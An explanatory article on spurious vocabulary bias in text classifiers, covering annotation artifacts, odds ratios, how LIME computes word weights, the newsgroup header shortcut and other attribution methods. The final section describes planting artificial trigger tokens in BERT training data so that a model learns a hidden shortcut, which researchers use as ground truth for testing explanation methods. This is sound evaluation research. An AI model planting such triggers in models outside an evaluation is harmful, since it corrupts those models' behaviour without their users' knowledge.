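# Detecting Spurious Vocabulary Bias in Text Classifiers with Local Explanations

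## What does it mean for a text classifier to be biased by vocabulary?

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories, usually with a probability for each. Examples include spam filters and systems that flag abusive comments or sort film reviews into positive and negative. To build one, developers collect texts already labeled with the right category and run a training procedure that adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. The model takes in a text as a string of tokens, each a word or part of a word, and nobody specifies which tokens should matter. Any token that helps predict the labels in the training texts can influence the output, even if it has nothing to do with the task. For example, one newsgroup classifier told two discussion topics apart partly by words from the email headers.

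A spurious correlation is an association that holds in the data but is not part of the task. A decision rule that uses such a correlation is called a shortcut, and it fails when the data change. Many shortcuts rely on generic words, which here are words whose meaning gives no reason to prefer one category over another. A classifier has a vocabulary bias when its output depends on such words.

### Why held-out accuracy does not expose a shortcut

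Developers usually check a classifier by measuring its held-out accuracy. They set aside some of the labelled texts, train on the rest, and report the share of the set-aside texts that the model classifies correctly. This detects a model that has memorised its training texts but not one that relies on a shortcut, because the set-aside texts come from the same source and contain the same accidental pattern. If a header word is associated with one category in the training texts, it is associated with that category in the test texts too, so a rule based on it scores well on both.

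Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a fake-news corpus of about 45,000 articles on which published classifiers routinely score above 0.98. All the real articles came from the Reuters agency and all the fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged, so the agency's name appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Verma describes each document as a pair made up of the content that bears on its truth and a "provenance signature" of style and formatting that comes from the publisher. Training only reduces errors on the corpus and does not favour the content, so if the signature is easier to extract, the classifier will learn to use it.

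DistilBERT, a small neural language model, reached an F1 score of 0.9993 on held-out articles (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses fakes or flags real articles as fake). When Verma trained it on some topics and tested it on others, its score fell from 0.9995 on held-out articles from the training topics to 0.689 on the new topics, even after a correction for the different mix of real and fake. On an outside benchmark of short claims rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, every model in the audit was hardly better than chance at ranking true claims against false ones. Claims are much shorter than news articles, so the change of genre may explain part of that last drop, but it can't explain the drop across topics.

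After the agency's name, the subject labels and the duplicate articles were removed, the F1 of a simpler classifier based on word counts fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814, and without its 1,000 most heavily weighted words it still reached 0.926. The shortcut was spread throughout the agency's house style. An earlier survey of misinformation detection, *SoK* (2023), reports that another classifier's accuracy fell from 0.995 on this same corpus to 0.727 on a separate set of 100 true Reuters stories and 0.673 on 100 true stories from the New York Times.

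### How a word becomes attached to a category

In the news corpus, the link came from both the choice of sources and the topic. The real and fake articles have no subject labels in common, so Verma could separate them perfectly using the subject label alone.

Abuse is rare in a random sample of posts, so researchers who build abusive language datasets raise its share by searching for it. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) compared three abuse datasets and found that each was built with some step of this kind, such as text search. The search terms then shape the dataset's vocabulary. If a team gathers abusive posts by following one public quarrel, the names in that quarrel will become associated with abuse in the data. The survey *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020) also traces topic bias to the source of the data and the method of collection. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand,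 Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) found that scores on popular datasets fall well below the published figures under more realistic conditions, and that the bias is most noticeable in datasets collected by focused rather than random sampling.

The best-documented cause is the habits of the people who write the examples. In natural language inference, a classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction). To build SNLI, the Stanford dataset for this task, researchers showed paid online workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. In principle, nobody can choose the right label from the hypothesis alone, because a sentence like "A man is asleep" might follow from one caption and contradict another.

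Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. It was right 67% of the time on SNLI, where always giving the most common answer yields 34%. On MultiNLI, a successor with more varied sources, it was right about 53% of the time, against 35% for the most common answer. This was possible because single words indicated the label. Workers under time pressure contradict a caption by negating it, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of contradiction. "Cat" became one as well, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Some of the words may have come from the instructions. The sample entailment that workers saw was "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" became markers of entailment. Gururangan and colleagues call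 such patterns annotation artifacts.

Replacing the workers with language models has not solved this problem, at least for models from 2023. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the same instructions. A classifier built on BERT (a language model that Google released in 2018) and shown only the hypotheses reached between 86% and 96% accuracy on the machine-written sets, compared with 72% on SNLI. The word "swimming" occurs more than 16,000 times in GPT-4's hypotheses, and 92% of those occurrences are in contradictions.

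Average accuracy hides the errors from vocabulary bias because counterexamples are scarce. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports 1,521 entailments with a negation word among 206,175 training pairs from MultiNLI. In a test set with the same proportions, a classifier could misclassify all such entailments and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

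### What a count of words can and cannot establish

The strength of such a link is easy to compute. Take an invented dataset of 1,000 texts, half in class A and half in class B, and one word:

| | Texts with the word | Texts without it |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | 110 | 390 |
| Class B | 5 | 495 |

The odds that a text contains the word are 110 to 390, or 0.28, in class A and 5 to 495, or 0.010, in class B. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of (110 × 495) / (390 × 5) ≈ 28, where 1 would mean no association. Of the 115 texts that contain the word, 96% belong to class A.

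This correlation is strong, but it describes only the data. A rule that predicts A when the word is present and B when it is absent gets 110 + 495 = 605 of the 1,000 texts right, because most texts of class A lack the word. A classifier with 95% accuracy on these texts must use other words, and it may not use this one at all. A classifier relies on a word if its output changes because the word is there, which a table of counts cannot show.

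*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) computed odds ratios for simple text patterns in MultiNLI, then used a language model to edit each pattern out of example pairs while keeping the correct label, and recorded how the classifier's probabilities changed. A list of negation words in the hypothesis had an odds ratio of only 2.86, but removing them lowered the probability of contradiction by about 8 points on average, and both classifiers in the study, BERT and RoBERTa, relied on them. Three other patterns, with odds ratios from 3.35 to 8.05, affected BERT but not RoBERTa, a later model of similar design. Both models were trained on the same pairs, so the odds ratios cannot explain this difference.

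The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, pairs a word like "always" in the premise with one like "never" in the hypothesis. It failed the test on both models, but that result deserves less weight than Ravuru and Srivastava give it. The pattern occurs in 1% of contradictions, and its average shift of 7.4 points was larger than for some patterns that passed, so a shortage of test cases may explain the failure as well as a real lack of effect does.

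### When a correlated word counts as spurious

"Excellent" is far more common in positive film reviews than in negative ones, and a classifier can reasonably use it because it expresses the sentiment that the label records. In natural language inference, "never" in a hypothesis correlates with the contradiction label, but much of that correlation comes from how workers wrote the hypotheses. Whether a hypothesis containing "never" is a contradiction depends on the premise. Both words could have the same odds ratio, so distinguishing the two cases requires knowledge of the task.

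Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that no single word, not even "excellent", should carry information about the label in a task that really tests language understanding. "Amazing", for example, can be negated or used sarcastically, so a competent reader judges the whole sentence. Gardner and colleagues call a task a competency problem if all labels are equally likely given any single feature. With two labels, this means p(y | x) = 0.5 for each word x.

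Real datasets deviate from this condition, and collecting more data does not help. Suppose "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative reviews, but whoever collects them discards each negative review containing the word with probability r and draws another. For every positive review with the word, 1 − r negative ones remain on average. The share of positives among reviews with "amazing" is then 1 / (2 − r), which is 0.5 without bias and approaches 1 as r does. With r = 0.1, the share is 0.526. Collecting more reviews in the same way does not change this share, but makes the bias easier to detect. In Gardner and colleagues' test, the deviation from 0.5 gives a z-score (its size in standard errors) of 0.5 after 100 occurrences of the word and 5.3 after 10,000. On SNLI, the test identified many more words than earlier methods had, including "for" and "to", which are only slightly associated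 with the neutral label but occur very often.

This describes what makes a dataset too easy, but it is too broad as a definition of "spurious". Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, explains where to draw the line. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with praise. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentence positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. In Eisenstein's toy model, the share of positive sentences among those about pizza is (1 + α)/2, where α measures how much these reviewers like pizza. Other reviewers may have a different α, even a negative one, but "amazing" keeps its meaning. A word can also affect the label without correlating with it. If exactly half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones use a negated verb ("isn't disappointing", "isn't great"), then neither "isn't" nor "great" is informative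 alone, although changing either one reverses the sentiment.

Negation words are hard to place on either side of this distinction. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) separates two properties of a word. Its probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if another fitting word replaced it. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding it to a text with a different label would produce the label being studied. A film director's name scores low on both, and a sentiment classifier should ignore it. "Not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, because removing it from "The differential will not grow" may remove a contradiction, but its presence alone does not create one. A good inference model has to use "not" together with the premise. For an auditor, reliance on a director's name is therefore a fault,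 while reliance on "not" is a fault only when the model neglects the rest of the premise-hypothesis pair.

Researchers call a correlation spurious for several different reasons. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed the literature and found very few papers that used a formal causal definition. Authors objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, would not carry over to new data, was not what a person would use, or could do harm. These reasons can conflict. For example, a careful human reader might well trust an article more because "Reuters" appears in its first line, though the word has no bearing on whether the article's claims are true.

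Social bias is vocabulary bias that harms a group of people. A toxicity classifier that raises its score because a comment contains "Muslim" or "gay" is biased by an identity word, a word that names a group of people, and this bias harms that group. A news classifier that depends on an agency's name has the same technical defect but doesn't single out any such group. Proebsting and Poliak therefore ran two studies on their machine-written data, one of words that give away the label and one of words associated with gender, race or age.

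### Explanations of single predictions

Counts describe only the data, so an auditor has to examine the model to find out which words it relies on. One common tool is the local explanation, which explains a single prediction, usually by giving each word of the text a score. A word's score for a particular category is called its attribution. If a header word has a large positive attribution for a category, the model appears to be using that word as a shortcut.

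How important a word appears to be to a classifier depends on the explanation method. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four common methods to one film review sentence and one BERT classifier. The word "eastwood" ranked as the most important in one explanation, the least important in two, and in between in the fourth. A developer who suspected that the classifier favoured certain names would not know what to conclude from these results.

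Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computed, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person. An explanation can have either without the other, and they consider a plausible but unfaithful one potentially the worst case, for instance when a judge reads it beside a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. An unfaithful explanation can also be useful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because the more convincing explanations accompany the correct answers, but they would learn nothing about how the model works.

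With vocabulary bias, how sensible an explanation looks tends to be a poor guide to how faithful it is to the model. A highlight on "excellent" looks sensible whether or not the classifier used the word, while a faithful account of a shortcut will often look absurd. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. They treat a map of word scores as a refutable claim about the model: erasing the highest-scoring words should change the output. Because every explanation simplifies the model, they expect no method to pass in every case, and they propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

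## How does LIME score words, and what did it reveal about a newsgroup classifier?

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is one of the most common ways to compute attributions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* and used it to show that the newsgroup classifier relied on email header words. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so the same procedure works for a simple word-count model and a large neural network. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted more than 21,000 papers citing LIME by January 2025.

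LIME deletes random words from a text, records how the classifier's probability changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. In this formula, each word raises or lowers the probability by a fixed amount. These amounts are called attributions, or weights.

### From deletions to weights

An auditor can use LIME to examine why a classifier assigned a text x to a category. Ribeiro and colleagues write f(x) for the probability that the classifier gives to that category. With more than two categories, LIME explains each one separately, and the same word can count towards one and against another.

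LIME describes each shortened version of the text by a list with one entry for each distinct word in the original, which is 1 if the word is still there and 0 if LIME has deleted it. The full text has the list x′ = (1, 1, ..., 1), and a shortened text z has a list z′ with some zeros. For example, removing "for" from "thanks for the file" leaves "thanks the file", whose list is (1, 0, 1, 1). The classifier itself may turn each word into a long string of numbers that a reader couldn't interpret, so the explanation uses only the presence or absence of words.

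To produce the shortened texts, LIME draws a number s uniformly at random from 1 to d, the number of distinct words in the text. It then picks s words at random and deletes all their occurrences. LIME repeats this 5,000 times by default, according to the software package's documentation. The classifier returns a probability f(z) for each shortened text z.

Versions close to the original text should count for more, because the explanation is meant to be local. LIME therefore gives each version a proximity weight:

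π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the full text and the shortened one, and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows. For text, LIME uses the cosine distance between the two lists, which equals 1 − √(1 − s/d) and so depends only on how many words are missing, not on which ones. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, convert the software's default width to a value that corresponds to σ² = 0.125 in this formula. At that width, a text that has lost a tenth of its words gets a weight of 0.98, one that has lost half gets 0.50, and one that has lost nine tenths gets 0.02.

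LIME then looks for a formula g(z′) = w · z′, which adds up the weights w of the words that are present. (The software also fits a constant, the intercept.) A good formula comes close to the classifier's real outputs, particularly for texts near the original, so LIME measures the misfit with a weighted squared loss:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

To compute the loss, LIME squares the difference between the classifier's output and the formula's output for each sampled text, multiplies the square by the text's proximity weight, and adds up the results.

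A formula with a weight for each of 200 words would be hard to read, so the user sets a limit of K words. The full definition of the explanation ξ(x) is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

where G is the set of all such linear formulas and "argmin" picks the one with the smallest value in the brackets. The term Ω(g) is zero if at most K words have a non-zero weight and infinite otherwise, which rules out longer explanations. Finding the exact solution would mean comparing every possible set of K words. Ribeiro and colleagues instead choose the words with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak weights to zero, and then fit the weights of the chosen words by ordinary least squares. The package uses other shortcuts of this kind. For K up to 6, it adds words to the formula one at a time, and for larger K it fits all the words and keeps those with the largest weights.

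The user sees up to K words, each with a positive or negative number. The procedure is fast when the classifier is fast. Ribeiro and colleagues ran it on a laptop in under three seconds, using 5,000 samples and a model made of 1,000 decision trees.

### A three-word example

Take an invented classifier that separates posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and a text with just three words, "posting", "host" and "church". The classifier computes

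P(atheism) = 0.50 + 0.30 (if "posting" is present) + 0.10 (if "host" is present) − 0.25 (if "church" is present)

LIME does not know this formula and sees only the outputs. A three-word text has eight versions, listed here once each, with proximity weights at the default width:

| Words kept | P(atheism) | Proximity weight |
|---|---|---|
| posting, host, church | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| host, church | 0.35 | 0.76 |
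| posting, church | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| posting, host | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| church | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| host | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| posting | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| none | 0.50 | 0.0003 |

The full text scores 0.65, so the classifier assigns it to atheism. Without "posting" the score is 0.35, and the classifier switches to Christianity.

The first four rows give the best linear formula. Deleting "posting" lowers the probability by 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, deleting "host" lowers it by 0.65 − 0.55 = 0.10, and deleting "church" raises it by 0.90 − 0.65 = 0.25. The weights are therefore 0.30, 0.10 and −0.25, and the intercept is 0.65 − 0.30 − 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.50. This formula also reproduces the other four rows exactly, so every squared error is zero. No other formula can have a smaller loss, and the proximity weights make no difference.

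They do matter once K is smaller than the number of words. With K = 2, leaving out "host" gives the smallest loss, and the other two weights change to 0.28 and −0.27 because the fit spreads the effect of the missing word over them. A short explanation can therefore be slightly wrong about the words it includes, even for a classifier this simple.

LIME's calculation does not distinguish "church", which has an obvious connection to the task, from "posting" and "host", which have none, so the auditor has to make that judgement.

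### The newsgroup classifier

Researchers have long compared text classifiers using 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 18,000 posts from 20 online discussion groups. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine to tell its posts on Christianity from those on atheism. A support vector machine finds a boundary between two categories of examples. In their model the boundary could be curved, so nobody could read a word's influence directly from the parameters.

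The classifier reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain its prediction for one post. The explanation included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. In the training data, "Posting" appears in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those are in the atheism category.

*Classification of text documents using sparse features*, a tutorial for the machine learning library scikit-learn, reproduces a raw post that shows where these words come from. The post's header has a line that begins "NNTP-Posting-Host:" and gives the name of a computer, and its subject line contains "Re:", the usual mark of a reply. LIME's software splits a text at every character that cannot be part of a word, so the hyphenated header label becomes three separate words. If the classifier reacts to the header line, LIME divides the line's effect among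 "NNTP", "Posting" and "Host", and each looks less important than the whole line.

Ribeiro and colleagues report that deleting the headers was not enough, because the classifier then picked up the names of prolific posters, which would be just as useless on texts from elsewhere. The scikit-learn tutorial shows how names can remain after the headers are deleted. In a linear classifier for four of the groups, "keith" was the most influential word for atheism and "caltech" was the fifth. Both occur in one participant's email address, which people quoted in the body of their posts when they replied to him.

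The April 2016 blog post *LIME*, by the method's inventors, describes a second classifier for the same two newsgroups. It is a random forest, a model that averages the outputs of many decision trees, with 500 trees and a test accuracy of 92.4%. The word "Posting" appears in 21.6% of the training examples, only two of which are about Christianity. The test set has a similar imbalance, with the word in almost 20% of the examples and again only twice in the Christianity category, so the test accuracy did not reveal the bias.

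### From a suspicious word to a shortcut

Alongside the 94% accuracy figure, the explanation gave a short list of candidate words, and nobody had to suspect the email headers beforehand. A person reading the raw posts would probably have skipped the headers.

Calling "Posting" a shortcut required LIME's explanation, a count of the word in the training data, and knowledge of newsgroup headers. LIME estimates how the output for one post depends on its words. If "Posting" had been equally common in both categories, its high weight might have been an accident of that post or of the random samples. The count ruled this out by showing a strong link between the word and one category, which the training procedure could exploit. But the count describes only the data, so the explanation was needed to connect the word to the classifier's output. Knowing what newsgroup headers are made it possible to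 judge that the word is irrelevant to the task.

The evidence is strongest for "Posting", the only word for which the paper gives a count. "Host" belongs to the same header line, so its count is probably similar. "Re" can appear in any reply in either group, and the only evidence against it is a single explanation. Even "Posting" cannot account for most of the classifier's accuracy, since 78% of the training posts lack the word.

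The blog post describes a direct check of LIME's weights for the random forest. The forest gave one newsgroup post a probability of 0.57 for atheism, and LIME assigned weights of 0.14 to "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP". If the weights are right, deleting both words should lower the probability to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the reported output was close to this. The prediction therefore depended on two header words, and without them the forest would have assigned the post to Christianity. This check confirms the linear formula for only one altered version of one post.

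The most convincing evidence that the support vector machine had learned the wrong thing came from outside the newsgroups. Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity, and compared the original classifier with one trained on a "cleaned" version of the posts, from which they had removed many of the features that would not carry over:

| Training posts | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on web pages |
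|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy on the web pages, so the original classifier had learned very little that was useful there. Part of its drop in accuracy may be due to the change of genre, since web pages are written differently from newsgroup posts. But the cleaned classifier was tested on the same pages and did almost 12 points better, which is hard to explain except by the removed features. A developer who chose by held-out accuracy would have picked the worse classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether people could pick the better one from explanations alone, and they proposed a method called SP-LIME for choosing which texts to explain.

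The scikit-learn developers found the same weakness without LIME. Their page *The 20 newsgroups text dataset* lists the most informative words for four of the groups in a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model based on word frequencies. It reports that the frequency of headers such as "NNTP-Posting-Host" helps to distinguish almost every group. When the developers stripped headers, signatures and quotations from the test posts, the classifier's F1 score fell from 0.88 to 0.77. Retraining it on stripped posts did not bring the score back up. The test posts are later than the training posts, so even a split by date did not expose the problem.

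For a model this simple, a list of its most informative words was enough to reveal the headers. LIME is useful for models that have no such list, such as a nonlinear support vector machine or a neural network.

### What theory proves about the weights

The newsgroup result shows that LIME can find a shortcut, but not how far to trust its weights in general. Mardaoui and Garreau studied this question and proved that, as the number of samples grows, the weights converge to fixed values that depend only on the classifier, the text and the settings. They also derived an exact formula for these values.

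The formula is much simpler if the kernel is so wide that all samples count equally and the text has many distinct words. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, give it in this form:

β_j = 3 · ( E[f | word j kept] − average over all words k of E[f | word k kept] )

β_j is the weight of word j, and E[f | word j kept] is the classifier's average output over all random deletions that leave word j in place. A word gets a high weight if the output tends to be higher when that word survives than when a typical word survives.

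A classifier that relies entirely on one shortcut word might output 1 if "posting" is present and 0 otherwise. When LIME keeps "posting", the output is always 1. The share of words that LIME keeps is equally likely to be anything from none to all, so a given word survives with probability 1/2 and two given words both survive with probability 1/3. When LIME keeps some other word, "posting" therefore also survives with probability (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3. This gives "posting" a weight of 3 × (1 − 2/3) = 1 and every other word a weight of 3 × (2/3 − 2/3) = 0. Mardaoui and Garreau show that these weights are exact at any kernel width for a classifier that only checks whether one word is present.

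LIME's weights are also provably linear in the classifier. If a model is the sum of two simpler models, its LIME weights are the sums of those models' weights. A random forest averages its trees, so its explanation is the average of the trees' explanations, apart from sampling noise.

The analysis also covers small decision trees. One example tree outputs 1 for a restaurant review that contains "food", or that contains both "about" and "everything". For a review with all three words, the simplified formula gives "food" a weight of 0.7, the other two words 0.2 each, and irrelevant words almost nothing. LIME therefore identifies the right words, but deleting "food" from that review would not change the output, because "about" and "everything" are still there. A LIME weight is an average over thousands of versions of a text with words removed, so it can differ greatly from the effect of removing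 only that word from the original text.

Many older classifiers are linear models based on TF-IDF, a score that is high for words that are frequent in the text and rare in the rest of the collection. For these models, Mardaoui and Garreau find that a word's LIME weight is about 1.36 times the product of its coefficient and its TF-IDF score. The factor is above 1 because each text's vector of scores is scaled to a fixed length, so deleting some words raises the scores of those that remain. The factor is roughly the same for all words, so it does not affect their ranking.

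These results agree with an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one review, so they knew exactly which words mattered. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those words on average. A simpler procedure that removes one word at a time did much worse on the trees, where removing a single word often has no effect. The same problem arises in the "food" example, and LIME handles it by deleting many words at once.

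The theory is less useful for deciding how many samples LIME needs. Mardaoui and Garreau's guarantee requires a number that grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and includes a factor above 10^69 at the default kernel width, which is far too many to draw in practice. In their experiments, 5,000 samples gave weights close to the predicted ones for reviews of about 30 distinct words, but this may not hold for other reviews or models. Knab and colleagues list unstable results, including variation between repeated runs, among LIME's five main problems.

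The kernel width is another source of doubt. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it and consider the default unsatisfactory. In one of their examples, the word "came" has a negative weight when the width is about 0.4 times the default and a positive weight when it is above 0.8 times the default. An auditor who looked only at the sign would reach opposite conclusions about whether the word counts for or against the category, depending on the width.

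Most current text classifiers are neural networks built on attention, a mechanism that sets how much each token contributes when the model combines the tokens of a text. Lopardo and colleagues extended the analysis to a classifier with a single attention layer, and to a version of LIME that replaces a deleted word with a placeholder token. They found that for long texts without repeated words, the weight LIME gives a word is approximately 1.5 times the difference between what the word contributes to the output and what the placeholder would contribute in the same position. If the two contributions are similar, the word gets a weight near zero even if its own contribution is large.

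The explanation therefore depends partly on the choice of placeholder. By default, the LIME package deletes words, and it inserts a placeholder only if the user asks it to treat each position in the text separately. Lopardo and colleagues warn that their result may not carry over to models with many layers, where approximation errors can accumulate. BERT and its successors have many layers, so no comparable guarantee exists for them.

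### What deleting words cannot express

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their method. One is that a linear formula cannot be faithful if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the text. Suppose a long post contains both "posting" and "host". One classifier outputs 1 only if both words are present, and another outputs 1 if either is. The simplified formula gives each word a weight of 0.5 for both classifiers, so an auditor who saw only the weights could not tell them apart. Yet removing "posting" changes the first classifier's output from 1 to 0 and has no effect on the second's.

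To guard against this, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear formula fits the sampled texts and showing the result to the user. The software returns such a measure, R², which is 1 for a perfect fit. In the example with two classifiers, it is 0.75 for both, under the same simplifying assumptions. The auditor can tell from a value below 1 that the weights leave something out, but not what it is.

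The other limit is that some behaviour does not depend on which parts of the input are present. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No patch of the picture is responsible, so hiding patches will not reveal the rule. A text classifier might similarly react to the length of a text or the order of its words. The package's option to treat each position of a word separately helps if a word matters in one place and not in another, but it still cannot reorder the text.

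For vocabulary bias, the most important gap of this kind is that LIME cannot assign weights to absent words, because it only deletes words from the text. In the newsgroup data, a post without "Posting" is more likely to be about Christianity, and a classifier could use the missing header as evidence. LIME's explanation of such a post would not mention "Posting". To detect this use of the missing header, an auditor would have to add the word to posts that lack it and see whether the prediction changes.

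Later researchers have also objected that random deletion produces broken text. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give the example of "The movie was bad", which can become "movie bad". A classifier trained on normal sentences may react unpredictably to such fragments, and the linear formula then describes its behaviour on text it will never receive in use. They instead have a large language model fill each gap with other words, so that the sentence stays fluent and every word that was not deleted stays in place. Half of the fillings are meant to preserve the predicted category, and half to change it.

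Mihaila and colleagues tested this on BERT classifiers with 150 texts, and scored each method by how highly it ranked the words that human annotators had marked as decisive. A score of 0.5 means a random order and 1 means perfect agreement. Their method scored 0.681 on sentences from film reviews, 34% above LIME. On judging whether a sentence is grammatical, it scored 0.598, 135% above LIME. The second comparison implies that LIME scored about 0.25, which is strange because it should do at least as well as a random order.

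These scores measure agreement with people, so they measure plausibility, not faithfulness. An explanation that correctly exposed the newsgroup classifier's reliance on "Posting" would score badly, because no annotator would mark that word as a reason to assign a post to atheism. The sampling method raises a similar concern because it is more likely to replace words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and these may not include header words. Fluent replacements may well show a classifier's behavior more accurately than fragments do, but confirming this would require testing classifiers with known shortcuts.

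## Which explanation methods find a word known to drive the classifier?

Researchers usually don't know which words a real classifier relies on, so they can't check whether an explanation is right. To create a case where they do know, they insert a made-up token into some of the training texts, tie it to one category, and train a classifier that comes to depend on it. A good explanation method should then give that token the highest score. Bastings and colleagues, whose four explanations differed on the word "eastwood", used planted shortcuts like this to compare LIME with three gradient-based methods. Later tests cover more methods and larger language models.

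### Five other ways to score a word

In the formulas below, f(x) is the classifier's output for one category on a text x, and a_i is the attribution of token i.

Occlusion removes one token and records how far the output falls:

a_i = f(x) − f(x without token i)

It takes one run of the classifier per token. A token that matters can still score zero if the remaining words keep the output high, as with "food" in the restaurant review above.

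Gradient methods need access to the inside of the network. A neural classifier turns each token into a vector x_i, a list of numbers (768 of them in the standard BERT model). The gradient ∇_i f(x) is a list of the same length. It gives the slope of the output for each number, meaning how fast the output rises or falls when that number changes slightly. One pass forwards and backwards through the network yields the gradients for all tokens. The gradient norm, also called the L2 norm, turns each of these lists into a single score by squaring the slopes, adding them up and taking the square root:

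a_i = ‖∇_i f(x)‖₂

A high score means that a small change to the token's vector would change the output a lot.

Gradient times input multiplies the slopes by the token's own numbers and adds up the products:

a_i = ∇_i f(x) · x_i

This estimates how much the output would fall if the token's vector shrank to zero, assuming the slopes stay constant.

Often they don't. Take an invented classifier whose output depends on one number x. The output equals 2x until x reaches 0.5, and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 1 the slope is zero, so both gradient methods give a score of 0, although setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan designed integrated gradients in 2017 to deal with this problem, which is known as saturation. Their method averages the slopes at m points on a straight line from a baseline b to the real text:

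a_i = (x_i − b_i) · (1/m) Σ ∇_i f(b + (k/m)(x − b)), summed over k = 1, ..., m

The baseline represents a text without information. It can be all zeros or the vectors of a padding or mask token. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 2 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 1, and the score is also 1.

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a payoff among the players. Here the players are the n words of the text, and v(S) is the classifier's output when only the words in the set S are present:

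a_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S that lack word i

A word's Shapley value is the average change in the classifier's output when that word is added to the text, taken over all possible orders of adding the words one at a time. Calculating it exactly requires the output for every subset of words, and a 20-word text has more than a million subsets. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, approximates the values from a limited number of subsets. One version, KernelSHAP, fits a linear formula to random subsets as LIME does, but with weights chosen so that the coefficients approach Shapley values. In practice the number of runs is small. For example, *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) used a version of SHAP with 500 runs of the classifier per email.

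The differences are easiest to see with the two classifiers from the previous section, one that outputs 1 only if both "posting" and "host" are present and one that outputs 1 if either is:

| | Both words needed | Either word enough |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion score of each word | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each word | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effect of adding each word alone | 0 | 1 |
| Interaction | 1 | −1 |

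Occlusion makes both words look irrelevant to the second classifier. Shapley values credit both words but do not distinguish the two classifiers, whereas the last two rows do. The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects, and Shapley values split it equally between the two words. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the interaction separately for this reason, although it studies the interaction between a classifier's image and text inputs, not between two words.

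The gradient norm is never negative, so it can show that a word matters but not which category the word favours. The other methods give signed scores, which are positive when a word supports the category and negative when it counts against it. This difference may partly explain why "eastwood" came first by gradient norm but last by gradient times input and LIME, because a word ranked last by signed score can be strong evidence against the category rather than irrelevant. An auditor can make the rankings comparable by dropping the minus signs, but this hides the direction of each effect.

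### How to plant a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues started from three English datasets with two categories each. SST2 has sentences from film reviews, averaging 20 tokens. IMDB has whole reviews, about ten times as long. The third, which they call Toxicity, has Wikipedia comments, 9% of which are toxic.

They added new tokens to the vocabulary, such as "#0" and "#1", so that no real text contained them. Then they drew texts at random from a dataset, inserted the new tokens at random positions, set the label according to the shortcut, and added the results to the training data, which made it 20% larger. They did this for three kinds of shortcut:

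- **Single token.** "#0" means category 0 and "#1" means category 1.
- **Token in context.** "#0" and "#1" fix the category only if a third special token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens are present and their order decides. "#0" before "#1" means category 0, and the reverse order means category 1.

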